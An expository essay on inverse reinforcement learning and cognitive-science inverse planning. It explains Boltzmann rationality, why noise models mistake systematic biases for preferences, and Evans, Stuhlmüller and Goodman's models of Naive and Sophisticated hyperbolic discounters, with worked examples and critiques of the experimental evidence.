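# Inverse planning and human bias: how cognitive science shaped the attempt to learn human values from behaviour

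## Inferring what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Cognitive scientists study much the same problem under the name inverse planning, because people constantly infer one another's goals. From about 2015, some AI safety researchers hoped that machines could learn human values in the same way. The difficulty is that a model can predict a person's behaviour accurately and still get his values wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) makes this point with the example of a man who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes he could quit. A program trained on a month of his behaviour will predict tomorrow's smoking very well, but if it treats his choices as a guide to his wishes, it will also infer that he wants to smoke.

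### States, rewards and planners

Researchers usually state the problem in terms of a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For the smoker, a state might record the time of day, the strength of his craving and whether he has a packet in his pocket. His actions are to light up, to hold out or to throw the packet away. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. For example, holding out now may well lead to a stronger craving in an hour. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action (this is the "Markov" part), so the state has to include anything in his past that matters. The reward function represents what he wants by assigning a number to each state or action. Most versions also fix either a final time step or a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards by a constant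 ratio per step.

The observer in IRL has all of this except the reward function, and watches a demonstrator, the person or simulated person whose behaviour serves as data. The demonstrator follows a policy, a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of each action.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of a person's skill, along with their forgetfulness, false beliefs and weakness for immediate temptations. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the planner a description of the environment as a second input, because the same person with the same wishes will act differently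 in different surroundings.

An observer can see only the policy. The smoker's policy could come from a man who wants to smoke and plans well, or from a man who wants to quit but plans badly when temptation is near. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer cannot tell which from behaviour alone, so every method of inferring values has to assume something about the planner.

### Running the planner backwards

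Once the observer has assumed a planner, Bayes' rule turns behaviour into beliefs about reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the calculation for MDPs:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of a reward function before any observation. P(behaviour | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a demonstrator with that reward function would have acted as this one did. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer computes the product for every candidate and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Ramachandran and Amir wanted a whole distribution rather than a single best answer because a typical record of behaviour fits several reward functions. In one of their small examples, the agent's policy makes sense if it values any one of three states. They also assumed that the demonstrator's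 policy stays fixed over time, which let them multiply the likelihoods of the separate steps.

The planner enters through the likelihood. A perfect planner would be a poor choice here, because a single slip by the demonstrator would have probability zero under the true reward function and would rule it out for good. The usual remedy is Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

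An action's value is the reward for taking it now plus the rewards the agent can expect from acting well afterwards. (The agents of Evans and colleagues differ slightly, in that they expect their own later choices to be noisy too.) The rationality parameter, β, is zero or greater. At β = 0 the exponential equals 1 for every action, so the agent is equally likely to choose any of them. As β goes to infinity, the probability of the best action approaches 1. In between, the better an action is, the more likely the agent is to choose it, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones.

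With only two actions, the probability of choosing the better one depends only on β and the gap between their values. It is 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), or about 0.73 when β and the gap are both 1.

Suppose a woman leaves her house for either a café (goal A) or a library (goal B), and can turn west or east at each of three corners. At every corner, turning west is worth one unit more than turning east if she wants the café, and one unit less if she wants the library. An observer sets β = 1, initially considers both goals equally likely, and sees her turn west three times.

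| Westward turns seen | Likelihood if A | Likelihood if B | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Each westward turn multiplies the odds on the café by e, about 2.7, so three turns bring them to about 20 to 1. If her third turn had gone east, it would have cancelled one of the others and left the observer with a probability of 0.73 for the café. β determines how much each turn counts. With β = 2 the same three westward turns give a probability of 0.998, and with β = 0 the observer learns nothing and the probability stays at one half.

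Because β and the rewards enter only as a product, doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers training AI models on people's judgments of their outputs, notes that β therefore can't be estimated unless the reward is already known in some case. In practice, β is usually set to 1.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the Boltzmann rule's exponential form with an argument from maximum entropy. If an observer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available by an average of ε, many probability distributions over choices are possible. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of these, meaning that it assumes the least beyond what the observer knows, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. The rule also obeys Luce's choice axiom, a principle from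 mathematical psychology under which the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is on offer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists this among the rule's attractions but argues that the field needs richer models of bounded rationality. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes the rule as the standard model of human decisions in learning from feedback, with β as a fixed measure of overall noisiness.

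### Why noise cannot represent a bias

The maximum-entropy argument also shows what is wrong with the rule. It assumes nothing about a person's errors except how much value is lost to them on average. The rule therefore leaves out the pattern that makes a bias a systematic departure from optimal choice.

The same arithmetic applies to the smoker as to the walk to the café. Each evening he either smokes or abstains, and the observer considers two hypotheses: abstaining is worth one unit more to him than smoking, or the reverse. Suppose he wants to abstain but smokes ten evenings in a row. With β = 1 and equal priors, the observer's odds that he prefers smoking reach about 22,000 to 1, and another ten evenings of smoking would make the error far worse.

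Lowering β does not correct the observer's mistake. Under the Boltzmann rule, the worse of two options never has a probability above one half, whatever the value of β, so the probability that a man who wants to quit smokes on ten evenings in a row is at most about 1 in 1,000. For a man who wants to smoke, the probability is 0.04 at β = 1 and close to 1 when β is large. An observer who infers β along with the reward will therefore still conclude that the man who wants to quit wants to smoke.

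If the smoker's lapses were instead occasional and random, the evenings of abstinence would outnumber them, and a longer record would bring the observer closer to the truth. But a bias recurs throughout the record, so an observer who expects only random errors will mistake it for a preference, however long the record is.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, trace the fault to the assumption that past choices carry no information about later ones once the reward and the present state are known. They describe a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. If the observer already knows that the walker just wants to get to the office, the Boltzmann rule predicts route B on the fifth day with the same confidence as on the first. Real people repeat themselves, so Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to whole policies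 instead of to separate runs of behaviour, which makes four mornings on route A count as evidence of a habit. Their method predicted human play in a cooperative cooking game far more accurately than the standard rule did. The reward was known in advance, however, so the result concerns forecasting what people do and does not show how much the method would help in discovering what they want.

When the reward is unknown, a noise model can produce a confident error or reveal almost nothing about the reward. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) simulates the inference for an imaginary Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper and leaves it until the last day. The first model assumes she is optimal apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, it gives a very high probability that finishing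 the task matters less to Alice than avoiding the tedium. She then does the work on day nine. No fixed preference explains both the waiting and the finishing, so the model attributes the whole sequence to heavy noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns close to where it started. A second model, which allows that she may discount hyperbolically (roughly, that a reward motivates her much more as it gets closer), never gives a high probability that she does not care.

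Unlike noise, a bias also shifts behaviour in a particular direction. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Anyone who knows about the planning fallacy, the human tendency to underestimate how long things take, will infer that she wanted to finish earlier than she did. A noisy-rational model gives no reason to favour that explanation over the opposite one, that she overestimated the time and wanted to finish even later.

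A similar problem arises when people are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann rule describes a failure to optimise, not this kind of learning. The paper has to assume separately that the learner's estimate of her own rewards approaches the truth over time.

The rule can still be useful. Laidlaw and Dragan cite successful systems that use it to help a person reach a goal that the machine isn't given in advance. In a narrow task that people do well, their remaining errors may be close enough to random for the rule to work. But Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the commonly used planners (perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and the related causal entropy maximisation) are all much simpler than the real relation between human preferences and behaviour.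 How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward function is used for.

### Ambitious value learning

Ambitious value learning is the proposal to learn a reward function that captures human values well enough for a very capable AI to maximise it safely. The AI would then serve people better than they can serve themselves, whereas a system that only imitated them could at best match them.

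Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine mimic that person perfectly, which in the smoker's case means smoking. To serve him better than he serves himself, the machine has to know which of his actions were mistakes. This is why Christiano wrote of IRL that "The error model isn't an afterthought – it's the main affair." The information about mistakes belongs to the planner.

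Searching for the most accurate model won't reliably find the right planner either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model on which this person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model with the right goal, but with small errors about how the tasks lead to it, can easily score lower. The first model is good for forecasting what the person will do tomorrow, but if a powerful system maximises that model's reward function, the person will get boring tasks forever and never achieve what they were working towards.

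One could object that closer observation would distinguish the two models, since someone studying for an exam behaves differently from someone who likes tedium for its own sake. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but are not reassured by it. They give a counterexample from the language models of the time. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet the models that predicted the next word best treated text as little more than a chain of words, and they outperformed models that tried to include the tree structure.

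## Two research traditions that inverted planning separately

Computer scientists and psychologists separately developed ways to infer people's goals from their behaviour by inverting a model of planning. The computer scientists wanted machines to learn skills by watching experts, and the psychologists wanted to explain how people read each other's intentions. By 2007 both groups were using almost the same equations, but they tested them differently. Neither group's tests could show whether an inferred reward function matched what a real person wanted.

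### Learning from experts

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave the first algorithms for solving it in a Markov decision process.

They assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally. A policy is optimal if the agent could never do better by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. For a fixed policy, the long-run value of each state is a linear function of the rewards, so comparing each alternative action with the policy's own gives a linear inequality. Any reward function that satisfies all these inequalities could explain the behaviour.

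Suppose a robot can move between two rooms, and always goes to the first room and stays there. The inequalities then require only that the first room be worth at least as much as the second. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this condition, but so do 0 and −50, or 0 and 0. An all-zero reward function satisfies the inequalities in every problem, because it makes every policy optimal. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell favoured reward functions under which the demonstrator's policy beats the next-best alternative by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards. Ramachandran and Amir later proved that, when the expert is optimal and the observer knows the expert's whole policy, this amounts to picking the most probable reward function under a prior on which most states are worth close to nothing.

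Their own method, Bayesian IRL, replaces this optimal expert with a Boltzmann-rational one whose policy never changes. It also assumes that the expert is trying to maximise his total reward rather than experimenting to see what happens.

A machine with a probability distribution over reward functions still has to choose one course of action. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it can average the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and follow the best policy for that average. This works because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, so its expected value across the distribution equals its value under the average reward function.

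To test Bayesian IRL, Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and simulated two kinds of imperfect expert. One had learned by trial and error but stopped a little short of the optimal policy, and the other looked ahead only a limited number of steps. Bayesian IRL recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and the policies it recommended lost less value. Ramachandran and Amir could measure this only because they had generated the rewards themselves, and nobody has a list of a human being's true rewards to compare against.

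Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a way to manage without one. They described each state by a set of features. For a driver, these might include the type of road, its speed limit and the number of lanes. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then the total reward of a journey is

reward = θ · f

where f counts how much of each feature the journey contains and θ gives the weights. A learner whose journeys have the same average f as the expert's earns the same average reward, whatever θ is. The learner can therefore match the expert's performance without ever discovering his reward function.

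Many different mixtures of behaviour produce the same average f, however. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the ambiguity by choosing, from all the distributions over paths that match the features, the one with the highest entropy. When actions have predictable results, this gives

P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f)

This is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole paths instead of single actions. It assumes that the demonstrator cares only about the listed features and that two paths with equal rewards are equally likely.

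The action-by-action rule in Bayesian IRL doesn't always give equally good routes the same probability. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B. One road out of A leads straight to B, and the other forks into two routes. Under the action-by-action rule, a driver is equally likely to take either road out of A, so the direct route has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. Under the path rule, each route has a probability of one third. The action-by-action rule also gives different probabilities for the return journey on the same roads. An observer using this rule could therefore mistake the layout of the roads for a preference.

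Unlike Ramachandran and Amir, Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on real people. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and modelled the local road network as an MDP with over 300,000 road segments as states. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action rule and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. The gain over the action-by-action rule was statistically significant but small.

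### Reading intentions in a maze

Psychologists came to inverse planning partly through experiments with infants. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed infants a coloured circle that repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach another object. They then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight, which suggests that the needless detour surprised them. Infants who had seen the same jumps without an obstacle looked equally long at both paths. The researchers concluded that infants expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently. Adults similarly explain behaviour by treating an agent as rational and asking what it believes and wants, a habit the philosopher Daniel Dennett had named the "intentional stance".

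*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005), a paper at the machine learning conference NIPS, turned this idea into a calculation. Vision scientists often call seeing "inverse graphics", because the brain must work back from an image to the scene that produced it. Baker and his co-authors proposed that people understand actions by "inverse planning". In their model, the observer uses Bayes' rule to infer an agent's goal, assuming that the agent follows the Boltzmann rule. Like the agents of Evans and colleagues, the agent in this model expects its own later choices to be noisy.

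They tested the model against the predictions of 16 adults, who watched animations of a mouse running through a box to a piece of cheese. In one condition, all four runs were more or less direct. In the other, the mouse first went to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box each time, although on the first run this was also the natural way to the cheese. After each run, participants rated which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting point. Those who saw the detours expected the direct path at first, but with every run they became more confident that the mouse would go through the middle. The model produces the same gradual shift. Its prior favours the simple goal of getting to the cheese, but each new detour is much more probable if the mouse also wants to visit the middle.

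Four years later, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used the same approach to find out what kinds of goals people attribute to others. Their paper opens with a woman who is walking down the street when she suddenly turns and runs the other way. Perhaps she is just behaving erratically. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for her next destination. The study turned these explanations into three models of the observer:

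- The single-goal model assumes that an agent pursues one fixed goal, so it has to treat every detour as noise.
- The changing-goal model adds a fixed probability that the agent switches goals after any step.
- The subgoal model allows the agent to visit one other place on the way to its final goal.

All three use the Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule. The study also included a simple heuristic that infers from the last step alone that the agent wants whatever it has just moved towards. Mathematically, this is the changing-goal model with the probability of a switch set to its maximum.

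In the first experiment, 16 members of MIT's subject pool watched a small circle move around a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The circle left a trail, so participants didn't have to remember its path. The grid contained three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that was either solid or had a gap in it. Participants were told the circles were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. The animation stopped before the alien arrived, and participants picked the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it. Baker and colleagues collected these ratings for 99 animations. The models penalize each step in proportion to its length, so a rational alien takes the shortest path.

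The animations with a gap in the wall show why the whole path matters. In some of them, the alien walked around the wall even though the gap offered a much shorter way to B. Participants concluded that it probably wasn't going to B, because it would otherwise have used the gap. Even when its next few steps could have led to either A or B, they rated A nearly twice as likely. The heuristic rated the two about equally, because it ignored the earlier part of the path. If the alien turned sharply towards B, participants switched to B at once. The single-goal model still gave A the higher probability, because it put too much weight on the earlier steps.

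In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting place, as in the mouse experiment. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, cross-validated so that a model with more parameters doesn't gain an unfair advantage.

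| Experiment | Single goal | Changing goals | Subgoals | Last-step heuristic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 2. Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 3. Future path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The first experiment alone is weak evidence that people need inverse planning to infer goals, because the heuristic did almost as well. On most of the paths, the goal was easy to infer from the last step, and the heuristic's serious errors all came from animations with a gap in the wall. The second experiment rules out the models in which the goal stays constant along a path, since they must produce the same inference for every point on it. In the third, the single-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more changes of goal instead of a return to the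 same spot.

No single model best matched participants' ratings in all three experiments. To address the concern that they had enough models to fit whatever people said, Baker and colleagues also calculated how well each model explained the aliens' movements, without using anyone's ratings. In every experiment, the model that best explained the movements also best matched the ratings. This is some evidence that people choose which type of goal to attribute based on the behaviour they see, although it comes from a small set of artificial mazes.

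### Adding beliefs to desires

The alien could see the whole maze, which was a major simplification. In ordinary life, someone may walk to a shop because he doesn't know that it has closed. An observer who overlooks his ignorance may wrongly conclude that he wanted to visit a closed shop.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum dealt with this in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), followed by a larger study, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017). They replaced the MDP with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the whole state. It holds a belief instead, a probability for each state the world might be in, and updates this belief as it looks around. It then chooses actions according to how much reward it expects given its belief. The observer infers belief and desire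 together:

P(belief, desire | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

In their best-known example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. He can see a Korean truck nearby, but a building hides a second parking space. He walks past the Korean truck, finds a Lebanese truck in the hidden space, and goes back to eat Korean food. Most people infer that he was hoping for a third truck, the Mexican one, even though it never appears. A model in which the student knew from the start where every truck was could explain his walk only as a mistake.

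An observer has to infer belief and desire together. Suppose the extra walk lowers the student's utility by 1 unit, and Mexican food gives him d units more than Korean food. If he thinks the Mexican truck is round the corner with probability p, the walk is worthwhile when p × d is greater than 1. A student who only slightly prefers Mexican food (d = 2) will walk if he thinks the truck is more likely than not to be there, while one who strongly prefers it (d = 10) will walk if he thinks the chance is above 10%. An observer who sees only the walk can't tell whether the student has a mild preference and is confident the truck is there, or has a strong preference and is doubtful, so the observer needs a prior over both belief and desire.

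Participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the hidden space. The full model matched their ratings well, although it did better on desires than on beliefs. The version that assumed an all-knowing student did much worse. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman's 2016 work on ignorant agents applies the same joint inference to learning preferences.

### What each group counted as success

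Ng and Russell gave two reasons to infer a reward function: to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert, and to discover what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Only the second requires the true reward function. A wrong one is enough for the first if it leads to good behaviour, and Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function.

They guarantee that the learner will do about as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own reward function. That is valuable if the expert is a good driver, but not if he is the smoker who wants to quit.

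Psychologists were modelling the observer, so their data were the observer's judgments and they did not need a true reward function. Baker and colleagues chose a goal for each path they drew through their mazes, but they never marked participants' answers against it. In one animation, the alien goes the long way round the wall and then heads for B. The experimenters had drawn it as a path to B, yet participants gave B a low rating before the turn. A model did better if it made the same mistake about the goal as the participants.

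This difference also changes the meaning of β. In IRL it describes how reliably the demonstrator chooses good actions, while in the maze studies it describes how reliably the observer expects the agent to choose them. The best-fitting value for the changing-goal model fell from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5 in the second, which used nearly the same paths, so participants seem to have expected the aliens to act less reliably. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have caused part of the drop, because they told participants in the second experiment that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go.

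### From observers to demonstrators

The psychologists knew about IRL from the beginning. Their 2005 paper cites Ng and Russell and describes IRL as perhaps the closest existing method to human reasoning about intentions. They objected that IRL's reward functions had too little structure, since people usually attribute goals that concern objects or other agents and may include subgoals. They also named modelling several types of agent, including irrational ones, as a future challenge. They were already applying Bayes' rule to a Boltzmann planner in that paper, two years before Ramachandran and Amir published Bayesian IRL. In 2007 Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe called their rule a "Boltzmann policy" in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*. In their 2009 *Cognition* paper, they listed "inverse reinforcement learning" among the keywords and treated it as another name for inverse planning. The same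 year, *Help or Hinder* extended the method to agents with goals about one another.

AI researchers later borrowed from cognitive science in turn. In a 2019 paper on learning human biases from behaviour, Shah and colleagues credited the Boltzmann model of human choice to Baker's group. But Baker's group had tested the model as a description of what observers expect people to do. Their results aren't evidence that it describes what demonstrators actually do, which is how IRL uses it. Suppose most people underestimate how strongly a craving affects a smoker. The best model of these observers will contain the same error, and a machine that uses it to interpret the smoker's behaviour will infer, as they do, that he must want to smoke.

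Baker and colleagues recognised the problem. In 2007 they proposed that people's intuitive theory of planning approximates the models of decision making that economists and psychologists have developed, but their experiments tested only the intuitive theory. In 2009 they accepted that human action may be irrational in many situations, and offered two explanations for why a rational model had fitted observers' judgements so well. The first is that people may be close to optimal at navigation, so observers are right to expect efficient paths. The second is that people's understanding of each other may be like their understanding of physics, where their mental models are often simpler than the world. If the second explanation is correct, the high correlations in the maze studies provide almost no evidence about how people choose.

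According to the simulation theory of mindreading, people interpret others by applying their own planning process to the other person's situation, so a good model of an observer would also be a model of how she plans. The main alternative is that people rely on a learned theory of behaviour, which could be wrong about their own choices as well as everyone else's. Inverse planning is compatible with both theories, though Saxe had argued against simulation in earlier work. The 2009 paper suggests an experiment to decide between them, in which researchers would measure how people plan their own routes through a maze, invert those policies, and check whether the result predicts how the same people interpret others.

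Even a clear result in favour of simulation would apply only to mazes. Researchers have to watch people making choices to learn how they choose, as Ziebart and colleagues did with the taxi drivers. Their model's predicted route matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route on 53% of the test trips. This was better than any rival model, but it leaves a lot of human behaviour unexplained. Taxi drivers also practise driving every day and have little to tempt them away from a sensible route. The smoker's evenings are a much harder test of the rule, and neither group had tried anything like them.

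## The 2016 models of ignorant and inconsistent agents

To interpret the smoker correctly, an observer needs a model of planning that includes temptation. Evans and colleagues introduced both the smoker and such a model in a paper they presented at the AI conference AAAI in February 2016. Their agents may hold false beliefs, and may discount the future in a way that leads them to abandon their own plans. An observer who uses this model to reason backwards from an agent's behaviour infers its beliefs and biases along with its preferences.

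### Naive and Sophisticated planning

Hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of a reward at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where the discount rate k determines how steeply value falls with delay. If k = 1 and delays are measured in days, $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, less than $110 in 31 days, which is worth $3.44. Someone who discounts this way will plan to wait for the $110, then take the $100 on day 30.

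An exponential discounter, who discounts rewards by a constant ratio for each day of delay, never changes her mind like this. As the two dates approach, both values grow by the same factor, so the larger stays larger. According to *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, a large literature finds that people discount money hyperbolically rather than exponentially, although some researchers question whether choices about money measure time preferences at all.

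The discount curve doesn't settle how someone plans a sequence of actions, because a plan depends on what she expects to do later. Evans and colleagues start from the Boltzmann rule and add the delay d to it:

P(action a in state s at delay d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

U is the reward function, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The delay d is 0 when the agent actually acts. The two types of agent, which economists had already distinguished in the 1990s, differ only in how they predict a′. A Naive agent imagines her future self choosing at delay d + 1, so she assumes her future self will weigh the options as she does now. A Sophisticated agent imagines her future self choosing at delay 0, as she really will.

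For example, suppose k = 1 and there is no noise. A donut shop is three steps from the start, and a vegetarian café is one step beyond it. The donut gives a utility of 10 on arrival and −5 one step later, when the diner feels ill. The café gives a utility of 0 on arrival and 14 one step later. Without discounting, the donut is worth 5 and the café 14. The table shows what each is worth to a hyperbolic discounter as she walks.

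| Position | Donut | Café |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 10/4 − 5/5 = 1.50 | 14/6 = 2.33 |
| After one step | 10/3 − 5/4 = 2.08 | 14/5 = 2.80 |
| After two steps | 10/2 − 5/3 = 3.33 | 14/4 = 3.50 |
| At the donut shop | 10/1 − 5/2 = 7.50 | 14/3 = 4.67 |

The Naive agent sets out for the café and still prefers it one step before the donut shop, but at the shop's door she gives in and chooses the donut. She had expected to walk past, because at the start she predicted that she would value the donut at 1.50 and the café at 2.33 when she reached the door.

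The Sophisticated agent correctly predicts that she will compare 7.50 for the donut with 4.67 for the café, so she knows that she will choose the donut if she takes the direct route. Suppose another route to the café avoids the shop but is two steps longer. Viewed from the start, the café is worth 14/8 = 1.75 by this route, which is more than the donut's 1.50, so she takes the detour. She would also accept three extra steps, but four would reduce the café's value to 1.40, and she would go straight for the donut. She discounts the future as steeply as the Naive agent does, so her foresight helps only if the detour around the temptation is short enough.

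The smoker can do something similar by throwing away his packet in the morning. An observer who allows only for random errors will find this hard to explain, since the smoker paid for the cigarettes and often smokes in the evening. An observer who considers Sophisticated planning can treat it as good evidence that the smoker wants to quit.

### Inferring the bias and the preference together

The paper's example is set on a grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. Alice follows the shortest path to the café until she is close to one of the branches, then turns off and eats there. Neither a preference for donuts nor one for the café explains her route, because the other branch was nearer to her starting point and she stopped before reaching the café. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the branch where Alice stopped.

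The observer considers many possible agents, each with a reward function U, a set of beliefs, a type (no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated), a discount rate k and a noise parameter β. Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior, a probability for every combination:

P(U, beliefs, type, k, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, beliefs, type, k, β) × P(U, beliefs, type, k, β)

Evans and colleagues gave each component an independent uniform prior over a bounded range. They wrote the agents as short programs in the language WebPPL and computed the posterior by exact enumeration, which was feasible because the grid was small.

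Under the model, either Alice's choices are extremely noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, the café must be worth more to her than the donut, but not by enough for her to resist the donut. In the earlier example, with the donut's rewards and k fixed, a Naive agent sets out for the café only if the reward for the meal there is more than 9, and gives in at the door only if it is less than 22.5. Alice's lapse therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on how much she values the café.

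Beth's detour also links the strength of her preference to her discount rate. In the earlier example, where the café is worth 14, an agent with k below about 0.54 could walk past the donut shop without stopping, so would have no reason to avoid it.

False beliefs add another possible explanation. Like the student looking for a food truck, the agent may be wrong about what is open. Suppose the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed. She may have wanted noodles, found it closed and settled for the café. If she was confident it would be open, her route fits this explanation only if she likes noodles a lot, but if she believed it was closed, her route is no evidence of how much she likes them.

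In a final example, the observer sees three walks by one agent. Two end at a donut shop and the other is Beth's detour. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, even though the number of visits suggests a preference for donuts. This probability rises if the prior makes heavy noise less likely. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts. It has to treat the detour as noise, so its predictions of the agent's later choices are vague.

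### Three experiments with human observers

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups judged Alice's and Beth's routes. Participants knew that the agent had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice's walk, the explanations were that she was tempted by the donut, wanted variety, preferred donuts, or found the café too far away. Participants rated temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's.

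The experimenters took these explanations from a pilot study in which people wrote their own. But participants already knew that the agent liked the café and had no false beliefs, so temptation was the most natural choice.

The second experiment gave participants no information about the agent's tastes or knowledge. In their own words, 31 participants explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. False beliefs and ordinary preferences were now more common explanations than temptation. One participant suggested that the agent hadn't known about the nearer donut shop. These explanations were also more probable under the model, because a Naive agent takes Alice's route only if her utilities fall within a narrow range, like the 9 to 22.5 range above.

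Evans and colleagues report that people and the model agreed on the three most likely categories of explanation. This is a weak test, because there were only four categories, including "other". The drop in temptation explanations is more informative. A single lapse is poor evidence of a bias, so an observer needs to know more about the agent before temptation becomes the best explanation.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks and judged whether the agent preferred the café or the donut shop. Although the agent had chosen the donut shop twice, 54% inferred a preference for the café, with a reported 95% confidence interval of ±7 percentage points. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority that agrees with the model, but the interval runs from 47% to 61%, which includes 50%. The interval is also narrower than it would be if each person gave one yes-or-no answer, since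 27 answers out of 50 give a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% interval of about ±14.

The roughly even split shows that people weren't all just counting visits, because almost everyone would then have chosen the donut. But 50 people guessing at random would also have split about evenly, so the result doesn't show that they recognised Sophisticated planning.

The similarity between 54% and 0.59 is also weak evidence that the model matches human judgement. The 54% is the share of people who gave one answer, while the 0.59 is a single modelled observer's confidence in that answer. If all 50 participants had been 59% confident that the agent preferred the café and had picked the likelier option, all of them would have chosen the café. The 0.59 also depends on the model's prior for noise.

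### Human judgment as the standard of correctness

Evans and colleagues judge the model against people's answers. They justify this by assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. Kumar (2016) calls human judgments a "gold standard" that the researchers adopted because preference-learning algorithms were still primitive. Kumar was writing in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, which funded the paper.

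This is a reasonable way to detect obvious mistakes. If a program infers that the smoker loves smoking and everyone who knows him disagrees, its planner is probably bad. There was also nothing else to check the model against, because Alice and Beth are paths on a grid and have no real preferences.

But a system meant to help people where their own judgment fails can't rely on that judgment for validation. Evans and colleagues acknowledged the problem, and their two priorities for further work were to find alternatives to human judgment and to try more realistic domains.

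One alternative is to ask people what they prefer. Kumar's summary includes a plan to compare the algorithms' inferences from real-world data with people's own judgments about their preferences. The smoker could then report his regret, which an observer can't see just by watching his evenings. But self-reports also have gaps. In slides about the paper, Evans and colleagues note that people act on preferences they can't report in numbers, such as those behind a skilled driver's decisions.

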